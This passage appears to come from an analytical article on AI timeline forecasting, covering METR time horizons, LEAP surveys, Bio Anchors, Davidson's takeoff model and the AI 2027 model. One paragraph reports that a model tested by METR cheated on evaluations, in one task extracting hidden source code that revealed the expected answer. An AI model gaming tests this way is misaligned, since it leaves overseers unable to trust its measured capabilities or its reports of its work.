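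The panel's longer-range answers are harder to explain. LEAP also asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. Reaching that from 1.5 hours takes 2.4 doublings, which would be complete in March 2027 at the faster rate and September 2027 at the slower one. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Even if the median expert meant the first day of 2030, that forecast implies a doubling time of 560 days, far slower than either precedent.

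### Innocent explanations for the LEAP forecasts

Both rates in the table come from 50% horizons, while LEAP asked about 80% horizons, and the two grew at different speeds in 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists 80% horizons of 20 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 25 minutes for GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 27 minutes for that model. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than tripled while the 80% horizon rose by about a third. A panellist who had followed the 80% figures through 2025 had a reason to expect slow growth.

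That reason had weakened by the time of the survey. The 1.5-hour baseline was already more than three times the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, although METR had changed its task suite in between. The two measures have also moved together over longer periods. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long but followed a similar trend, and METR still describes the trends as very similar.

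Panellists may also have been forecasting what METR would publish. METR warns on its tracker that it may skip releases, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon. This concern is stronger for the eight-hour question. If 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, well above the 16 hours that METR's suite could measure reliably.

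A median also hides disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who introduced LEAP, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A median close to the slower trend could come from a panel in which some experts extended the faster trend and others expected progress to stall.

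### What happened after the forecast

On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. Measured in doublings, the horizon had grown almost nine-tenths as much as the median expert had expected by then.

The horizon took longer than 18 days to double, because METR adds models some time after their developers finish them. The result could also be a lucky measurement or an unusually strong model, in which case slower growth should follow. Even if the horizon doubled only every 207 days from 8 May, it would reach about 6.9 hours by the end of December.

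No later measurement had replaced this one by early October. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), based on METR's data file as of 6 October, gives 8 May as the last logged update. METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts.

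Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November, which makes the final scoring harder because changing the task suite can shift the measured horizons. LEAP's question runs to the end of December, so the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours could still prove close if METR adds no stronger result on a comparable scale.

### Changing an observed input

A structural model can include a precedent that hardly affects its answer. An analyst can test for this by changing one observed input, such as the current time horizon, and rerunning the model with everything else fixed. The test requires access to the model and some idea of how far the answer ought to move.

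In the earlier example, five doublings of 89 days lead from 320 minutes to month-long tasks. If today's horizon were half as long, the model would need a sixth doubling, and the date should be 89 days later. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the date is only 53 days later. The difference grows as the starting point falls. With a horizon of 19 seconds, the steady model's date is 890 days later and the accelerating model's is 342 days later. However low the starting point, the accelerating model's date can't move by more than about 525 days, because its doublings shorten fast enough that even an unlimited number of them would take a limited time.

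An analyst who saw only the model's output might think it relied on METR's measurements, but the date depended mainly on the assumed acceleration. Critics of the timeline model behind the scenario *AI 2027* found that its forecast also changed little with its starting horizon.

An unresponsive model may still be right. If an electricity shortage determines the forecast date, today's time horizon shouldn't matter much. The test is also artificial, since anyone who learned that the best AI could manage only 19-second tasks would revise the growth rate and probably the whole model.

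Forecasters' responses to real news provide a less controlled test. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) describe how they responded to METR's new suite and to results for three more models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

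Their forecast clearly responded to the record, but the size of the response is hard to interpret. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which at a steady four months each would bring the date forward by about six months even if the doubling time had not changed.

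LEAP's eighth wave provides an unplanned test of whether forecasters neglect precedents, because panellists who answered after 8 May could have seen the new result. However, people who answer late may differ in other ways from those who answer early. LEAP could avoid this problem by showing the recent trend to a randomly chosen half of its panel.

### Checking whether revisions predict errors

Forecasters who use their information well can't predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expected new data to raise their estimate, they would already have a reason to raise it. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance might think next month's data is equally likely to move them to 60% or to 20%, but the average has to be 40%. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) applies this principle to AI forecasters and suggests that a hunch about one's next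 update is a reason to update now.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, turned the idea into a regression, which they applied to surveys of economic forecasters:

outcome − new forecast = α + β × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

The earlier and revised forecasts must concern the same outcome. If forecasters raise their estimate from 2 doublings to 3 and the outcome is 4, the revision and the remaining error are both 1. If the error equals the revision across many questions, β is 1. A positive β points to underreaction, because the outcome tends to lie further in the direction of the revision. A negative β points to overreaction.

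The coefficient corresponds to a particular speed of learning. Suppose that forecasters on average close a fraction K of the gap between their old forecast and the eventual outcome. The revision is then K times the gap and the remaining error is (1 − K) times the gap, so

β = (1 − K) / K

A β of 1 means forecasters closed half the gap, and a β of 3 means they closed a quarter of it. K corresponds to the Kalman gain in the updating rule.

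Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread signs of underreaction in US and international data. But they designed their test to show whether forecasters lack information, and rational forecasters can lack information too. Suppose each forecaster sees a different noisy signal and sensibly moves only part of the way towards it. Averaging their forecasts cancels out the noise but not the partial adjustment, so the average underreacts even though each forecaster responded correctly.

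This explanation is weaker for AI benchmarks, because forecasters mostly see the same public results. If everyone responds correctly to one shared signal, their revisions don't predict their errors. But forecasters might not all see the results at the same time, and busy ones may not update a forecast until their view has changed enough to justify the effort.

Testing individuals separately avoids the problem with averages. In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Jeff Fuhrer examined individual answers to two surveys of professional forecasters and one of consumers. He found that people underreacted significantly to new information and seemed to anchor on long-run averages or other prominent values.

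The regression needs many outcomes that people forecast at least twice, and few AI surveys have those yet. LEAP has repeated one question, about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 is a technology of the century. Among the 264 who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The errors won't be known until 2040, but in the meantime analysts can check whether later revisions continue in the same direction, since successive revisions by a good forecaster should be unrelated.

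### The Metaculus dates for weakly general AI

About 1,800 forecasters have answered *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question that a user named Anthony wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus. To qualify, a single system has to pass a set of tests and, according to The Decoder, be able to explain its actions. The table shows the forecast on four dates.

| Date of the forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 75% chance by |
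|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 19 April 2027 | 5 June 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | – | 17 October 2027 | – |
| 20 June 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 23 June 2028 | March 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the community's median date moved 14 months later. Repeated moves in one direction look like the drift a good forecaster should avoid, and might lead someone to conclude that the community was slow to accept disappointing news.

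However, a forecaster's median date can move later without any change of mind. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every month, and a 50% chance of happening within the next four years. If a year passes without the event, it still has a 50% chance of happening within the next four years, so the median moves a year later. This doesn't break the rule against predictable revisions, because the event might have happened during that year, which would have moved the date much earlier, and the small move later balances that possibility.

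The August 2025 forecast shows how large this effect could be. If the probability is spread evenly between the dates in the table, about a third of it falls before 20 June 2026. Removing that third and rescaling the rest gives a median of about May 2029. A smoother curve would make the median a few months earlier, but probably not as early as the 23 June 2028 that Metaculus showed. Forecasters therefore moved the date later by less than the passage of time alone would justify, possibly in response to mildly encouraging news.

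The reversal by October is easier to interpret. Another four months had passed without the event, yet the Metaculus median had moved to a date almost ten months earlier. The passage of time alone can't explain that, so either forecasters changed their minds or different people were forecasting. FutureSearch found a similar reversal among researchers who publish forecasts for the automation of most cognitive work. Several moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

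Steady underreaction would move a forecast repeatedly in the same direction, not one way and then the other. A reversal could reflect overreaction to a quiet year or a sensible response to mixed news. An analyst can't tell which from one unresolved question, and can't use the regression until the outcome is known.

### Reading the written rationales

Forecasters sometimes explain their numbers, and an analyst can check whether those explanations use past data. Ideally the analyst writes down the criteria before reading the explanations and doesn't know which forecasts turned out well. Useful criteria include whether the forecaster states the latest value correctly, mentions a past rate of change, and gives a reason for expecting a different rate. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of LEAP rationales to find the reasons behind fast and slow forecasts, so there is enough material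 for such a test.

Rationales that never mention a relevant trend suggest neglect, especially if their forecasts were worse than the others. But people leave out what seems obvious, and may choose a number by intuition before writing an explanation. Other forecasters describe a trend accurately but barely use it in their forecasts. Comparing each rationale with the weight its forecast implicitly gives the trend would identify these cases.

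Rationales can also show that a forecaster considered a precedent and had a reason to discount it. Todd explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would continue or revert to its earlier pace. Settling halfway between the two would follow the weighting rule if both seemed equally reliable. He also admits he failed to see that on a logarithmic scale a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. That error concerns how to project a trend, and a person could make it while giving the trend full weight. Todd wrote this after he knew the results, though, so it is weaker evidence than a rationale written at the time.

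### Checking whether the outcome had already happened

Neglect is easiest to establish when someone predicts that an event that has already happened is still years away. The analyst only needs to check that the result was public before the person made the forecast, because nobody can neglect a precedent they had no way of knowing about.

This distinction matters for the LEAP question about time horizons. Todd dates the three-hour horizon to April, while METR published it on 8 May. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and sometimes takes much longer to publish. So a model with a three-hour horizon may well have existed when panellists were working from a baseline of 1.5 hours. They couldn't have known its score, but they could have allowed for the usual delay.

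An outcome that comes soon after a forecast is less direct evidence that the forecaster neglected precedents. After joining LEAP in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, for the same date, and AI reached 53% a year early. Both forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

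To tell whether forecasters neglected precedents, an analyst would need to know how likely they thought it was that results would come early. A median forecast doesn't show this, since a forecaster with a later median could have had a range wide enough to include the early results. The early results could also reflect a real acceleration that earlier data didn't show, in which case a forecaster who gave the precedents full weight would have missed it too.

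### Hindsight, selection and shared causes

Hindsight makes the right precedent look obvious. Anyone who studies the LEAP forecasts now knows that the horizon passed three hours in May, so the 131-day doubling time seems the natural choice. Panellists could have used that figure, which METR had published in January, but they could also have used several others. Analysts can guard against this bias by recording, before they know the outcome, which precedent they think is relevant and how much weight it deserves.

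Anyone checking whether forecasters neglected precedents also needs to choose questions without looking at the results. If 100 forecasts are perfectly calibrated, about ten outcomes will still exceed their forecast's 90th percentile, and an article about those ten would make the forecasters look badly wrong. Todd reduces this problem by including outcomes that didn't surprise him, such as AI's small effect on employment and economic output. The choice of measure can also change whether forecasts look too low or too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on real research tasks to argue that people who extended benchmark trends had expected too much.

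Several surprises can come from a single cause. If a new training method improves both mathematics and programming, forecasters who didn't foresee it will be wrong on every benchmark that tests either skill. When n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.6 would count as fewer than two.

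Outdated starting values can also make a forecaster appear to neglect precedents. If published measurements lag by two months and the horizon doubles every 131 days, a listed value of 1.5 hours corresponds to about 2.1 hours today. The lag matters less if the final measurement will be equally late. Starting values may also be wrong. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling.

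Even without these problems, an analyst could learn very little from a single miss. A panellist who gave the two LEAP trends roughly equal weight would have predicted about 4.5 hours for the end of 2026, 0.4 doublings above the experts' forecast of 3.4. Measurement error and ordinary surprises could easily move the outcome by a full doubling. With errors of that size, an analyst would need more than 20 independent questions to tell the two kinds of forecaster apart with reasonable confidence.

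## Timeline models built on computing power

Many long-range forecasts come from structural models, and analysts can check a model's assumed growth rates long before they can score its forecast. The best-known of these models, Bio Anchors, is now six years old. Ajeya Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, to estimate when developers would be able to train *transformative AI*. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she defined this as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that an economy doubling every 25 years would instead double every two and a half. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

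### How Bio Anchors arrives at a date

The model estimates how much computation it takes to train a transformative AI and how much developers will be able to afford, then finds the year when they can afford enough. It measures computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer).

For the amount needed, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from the human brain. Her central estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she allowed ten times as much for an AI because engineers' designs are less efficient. The computation for training is then

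training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the 10¹⁶ FLOP the AI uses for each "subjective second", the processing that corresponds to one second of human thought. H is the *effective horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the AI has improved it. N is the number of such stretches of experience in training, which rises with the AI's size according to a formula from earlier experiments.

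H reflects how long an AI must wait for feedback during training. An AI learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company might wait years. METR's time horizon instead measures the length of tasks a finished system can do. Cotra thought any value of H from one second to several years was plausible and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the training compute required ranged from 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ FLOP for long ones. Even 10³¹ FLOP would give the AI about 32 million years of subjective experience.

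She considered three other biological quantities: the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, the information in the human genome, and the computation all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. The table shows her median requirement for each anchor and how far she assumed better algorithms would reduce it.

| Anchor | Requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Time for algorithms to halve it | Largest total reduction |
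|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Cotra gave each anchor a probability and combined them into one distribution. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, explains that the rest of the model depends on three trends: how much developers will spend, how fast the price of computation falls, and how fast algorithms improve. Spending and price determine how much physical computation a developer can buy. Multiplying this by the gain from better algorithms gives **effective compute**.

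If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, then getting from today's level C to the requirement R takes

years = log(R / C) / log(g)

OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, a little above the medium-horizon anchor, is a trillion times higher. At 3.6-fold growth a year, developers would reach it in about 22 years, or by 2042. Cotra's median was ten years later, partly because some of her anchors need far more computation and partly because growth in her model isn't constant. For example, algorithms stop improving once they reach the limits in the table.

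### Davidson's model of AI research that speeds itself up

In Bio Anchors, AI progress has no effect on how fast its inputs grow. Tom Davidson added that effect in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that his model kept Cotra's method for estimating the computing requirement but divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As AI takes over more of these tasks, research speeds up, which produces better AI sooner.

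The main new parameter is the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of the tasks and one that can do all of them. Davidson's central estimate was four orders of magnitude. Without any feedback, developers would cross that gap in about seven years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, or four years if it grew 10.7-fold. The time is shorter in the model because AI does some of the research and investors put in far more money once they see what it can do.

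These additions moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Alexander's second article on the subject, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). In Davidson's model, most of the acceleration comes near the end, when AI can already do most research tasks. If METR is correct in estimating that AI research work explains most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, the acceleration started earlier than in Davidson's model.

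### Comparing the assumptions with later data

Alexander took his figures from John Crox's 2025 comparison of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which combines physical computation and algorithmic progress, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. In Epoch's data, it grew about 10.7-fold a year. Physical computation alone grew 3.6-fold, as much as they had expected from both together, and algorithms improved 3-fold.

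Most of the shortfall came from algorithms, which the forecasters had expected to improve by only about 30% a year. That leaves roughly 2.8-fold growth for physical computation in the original forecasts. The table shows how long growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take with one assumption corrected at a time.

| Assumptions corrected | Physical computation (per year) | Algorithms (per year) | Effective compute (per year) | Time for twelve orders of magnitude |
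|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 22 years |
| Physical computation | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 years |
| Algorithms | 2.8-fold | 3-fold | 8.3-fold | 13 years |
| Both | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 10.7-fold | 12 years |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten years. An error in the growth rate has such a large effect because it changes the time needed to close the entire gap between the current level and the requirement, whereas a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth.

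*Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which appears to be Crox's comparison, gives somewhat different figures: 2.5-fold growth in Davidson's interactive model against 12-fold in Epoch AI's data. It also shows that faster growth explains only part of the change in the date. Entering the new growth rates moved the forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Moving it to about 2030 also meant cutting the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

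That cut relied on the author's judgment that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The author then used Davidson's assumptions to work out how much further AI had to go. *Takeoff speeds update* describes the 2.5% figure as hard to ground empirically and gives a plausible range of 1% to 10%. With the most aggressive inputs, the model projected that AI would automate every task by the end of 2026. METR's November results on AI-designed evaluations make that very unlikely.

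Alexander concludes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Nobody has built transformative AI, so he is comparing Cotra's date with newer forecasts, not with an outcome. The data show that she underestimated the growth of effective compute, but not that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough. If the true requirement is much higher, 2052 could still be close. Cotra had moved her forecast to an earlier date well before the retrospectives. Convergence Analysis, a research group that surveyed timeline forecasts, reports that by 2022 she gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040.

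### Whether Cotra neglected the precedent

Cotra's main evidence about algorithms was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image classification. They retrained six models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each one needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 1/44 as much as AlexNet, and the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year.

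She then assumed halving times of two to three and a half years. The 30% annual improvement in Alexander's comparison gives about half as many halvings per year as in the record. If she started from an assumption of no improvement, this implies that she gave the record a weight of about 0.5.

She had read the record carefully and gave reasons for the discount, although it looks like precedent neglect. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet measure how much computation a transformative AI needed, so progress towards one would have to be indirect. Such an AI might also require separate advances in language, vision and movement. She warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, and that some readers would want to adjust the rate the other way.

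The discount also explains less than half of the error. If Cotra had used the 16-month halving time unchanged, effective compute in the forecast would have grown about 4.7-fold a year and taken 18 years to cover twelve orders of magnitude. That would have moved the date from 2042 to 2038, still six years later than the growth rates measured since then imply.

Most of the remaining error came from the choice of reference class. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the large reductions in the computing power it required. Alexander cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varied tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and work on the most advanced AI is hard. Other records of algorithmic progress would not have helped Cotra much, because software for one type of optimisation problem had halved its computing time about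 every 13 months, and an older study of six fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra could have allowed for a poor reference class by using a range of trends. She published conservative and aggressive versions of her forecast, but each version used fixed trends in prices and algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued that this made the model overconfident. Helped by two more years of data, he also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed.

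To see the effect of that omission, suppose a forecaster in 2020 had thought annual improvements of 1.3-fold, 1.7-fold and 3-fold equally likely. With physical computation growing 2.8-fold a year, the same twelve orders of magnitude would take 22, 18 or 13 years, so this one uncertain parameter would have spread the date over almost a decade. Cotra's published distribution instead gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, written soon after the draft appeared, notes that she spent most of her time on the requirement, where her distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on the trends.

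### Current estimates of algorithmic progress

The 3-fold rate in the retrospectives is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also uses it, attributing the gain to new training techniques and better data. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of 6-fold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

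They began by combining the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that a model's score C depends on its training computation F as follows:

C = k × log(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. To measure k separately, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and found an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

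The range is wide because k appears inside an exponential and the data come from only three families of models. Two imply annual gains of 4-fold and 5-fold. The third, LLaMA 3.1, implies 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues trust it less because they can't explain the difference. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms at each date rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9-fold, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold. The rate may also depend on scale, since some improvements save more computation in large training runs than in small ones.

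With physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year, covering the twelve orders of magnitude would take 22 years if algorithms never improved, the same as in the original forecasts. It would take nine years if algorithms also became 6 times more efficient each year, and just over five if they became 50 times more efficient each year. Starting from 2020, the 50-fold rate would have produced transformative AI in 2025. Since this didn't happen, either algorithms improved more slowly or the requirement is higher than 10³⁵ FLOP.

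Physical computation is easier to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. This is faster than the 3.6-fold a year in Alexander's comparison. *Takeoff speeds update* assumed that growth would begin to slow in 2025 as training runs became more expensive, but company spending has shown little sign of slowing so far. As of November 2026, Anthropic's spending on computation was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This spending includes the cost of serving customers, so it is only a rough guide to the size of training runs.

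### The criticisms by Yudkowsky and nostalgebraist

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the computation used by brains or by evolution is a poor guide to how much an AI needs, and that new methods would probably make the calculation irrelevant. He expected AI to arrive before 2050 whether or not deep learning was enough, because he thought that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first.

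Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions the report didn't make. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates but wrong about the reason, because larger training runs and steadily improving algorithms have produced most of the progress since 2020.

The reply *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* disputes this, arguing that the reasoning models of 2024, which use extra computation on each answer, were exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter replied that reasoning models had provided about two years of nearly free progress, but that using more computation per answer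 soon costs more than hiring a person.

The timing of the speed-up slightly favours Alexander. Ho and colleagues looked for a break in their capability scores and found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. But their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated records that contained none, so both the break and its date are uncertain.

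The reply's stronger point is that combining several rough estimates reduces error when each is roughly right, but not when the method behind them has no connection to the answer. One of Cotra's anchors counts the computation of every animal in evolutionary history, most of it in nematode worms. Alexander responds that removing all the anchors except a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The worm computation therefore matters little, but the forecast depends on the brain anchor, which nobody can test until transformative AI exists.

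The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue. That concern has mattered little so far, since prices have fallen roughly as Cotra expected. But he added, almost in passing, that her forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers and very little research. This criticism has held up better than any of the others, because the algorithm forecast caused most of the error.

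The forecast from Cotra's model depends heavily on the trends entered into it. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* ran the model with superforecasters' predictions for the price of computation and for spending, taken from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. This gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas Cotra's own inputs had given more than 50% by 2052. Asked directly, the median superforecaster gave only 3.75%. The superforecasters evidently put little trust in the model, but their inputs were not clearly better than Cotra's. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compared both forecasts for 2025 hardware prices with Epoch AI's data and concluded that both were wrong, with Cotra's closer.

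### Forecasting from past failures alone

Davidson had earlier tried to forecast AI without estimating how much computing power it would require. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, he treated each year of AI research as an attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and used the failure of every attempt so far to estimate the chance of later success. The approach is only "semi-informative" because it leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to succeeding.

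The method extends a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If p is the chance of success that a forecaster would have given the first year, then after n years of failure the chance for the next year is

1 / (1/p + n)

Laplace's original rule sets p at one half, which is far too optimistic for a technology this ambitious. Davidson instead chose a central value of 1 in 300 by looking at reference classes such as ambitious technologies that scientists seriously pursued and mathematical conjectures that took decades to prove.

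AI became a research field in 1956, so by the end of 2020 researchers had tried for 65 years without success. With p at 1/300, the chance of success in the following year was 1 in 365. The cumulative chance reaches 4% by 2036, 18% by 2100 and 50% only in 2384. Davidson also tried versions in which the number of attempts grows with the number of researchers or the amount of computation, which give higher chances. His overall estimate was about 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

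A forecaster who relies on precedents can get a much later date than one who relies on a structural model. Davidson's rule and estimates of effective compute growth both use past outcomes, but the rule counts only complete success. It therefore treats the years from 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, even though ChatGPT and AI agents that write software appeared in that period. Under the rule, those six years lower the chance of success within the next 16 years from 4.2% to 4.1%.

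## The AI 2027 timeline model and its first results

Cotra and Davidson both had to guess how much computation it would take to train an advanced AI. By 2025, forecasters could instead extrapolate from METR's time horizons, a record of AI capability. The best-known attempt accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their co-authors published in April 2025. The scenario describes month by month how AI might automate coding in early 2027 and become superintelligent later that year.

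The authors considered 2027 plausible, but it was not their central forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set out the model behind the scenario's dates in *Timelines Forecast*. They forecast when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

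### How the model extends the time horizon

The simpler of AI 2027's two methods counts the doublings between the current time horizon and the one a superhuman coder would need. It starts from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and treats that figure as exact.

Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. They weighed METR's doubling times of about seven months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024, along with 2.5 months on a separate coding benchmark. If they had considered only METR's two rates, 4.5 months would imply a weight of about 0.56 on the recent one.

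The required horizon was much less certain. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to manage six-month projects in a real company. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are easier than real work in some ways and its human testers are slower than a company's own experts. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months, partly because the human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes. All these figures are in working time, so a year is about 2,000 hours.

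Finally, the forecasters estimated how likely the doubling time was to change. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady exponential growth, 45% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth in which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The table shows how long each kind of growth would take to reach the required horizon, using the median values.

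| Forecaster | Horizon required | Doublings needed | Each doubling 10% longer | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 9.9 | 71 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| Lifland | 10 years | 16.3 | 168 months | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's requirement is more than 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference adds over two years if the doublings are steady, but only eight months if they keep getting shorter.

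The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems than they have released. It also assumes that AI speeds up AI research along the way, so even the "exponential" version accelerates in calendar time. Across thousands of simulations with randomly drawn values, both forecasters had a median of 2027.

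Lifland trusted their other method more. It estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and then adds time for the gaps between that benchmark and real work. Forecasters had little data on most of these gaps. For example, Lifland thought AI would take six months to learn to work without automatic feedback, while professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated 18 months. With this method, Lifland's median was December 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2032. After allowing for factors outside both models, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

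### Why shrinking doublings finish by a fixed date

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time, then n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total time approaches 10T. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all future doublings together fit within 45 months. Counting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite at the start of 2029.

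Solving for n gives the horizon after t months:

H(t) = H₀ / (1 − t/45)^6.58

H₀ is the starting horizon, and the exponent 6.58 makes the horizon double in the first 4.5 months. The table compares this curve with steady doubling, before accounting for AI speeding up research.

| Months after April 2025 | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 hour | 1.1 hours |
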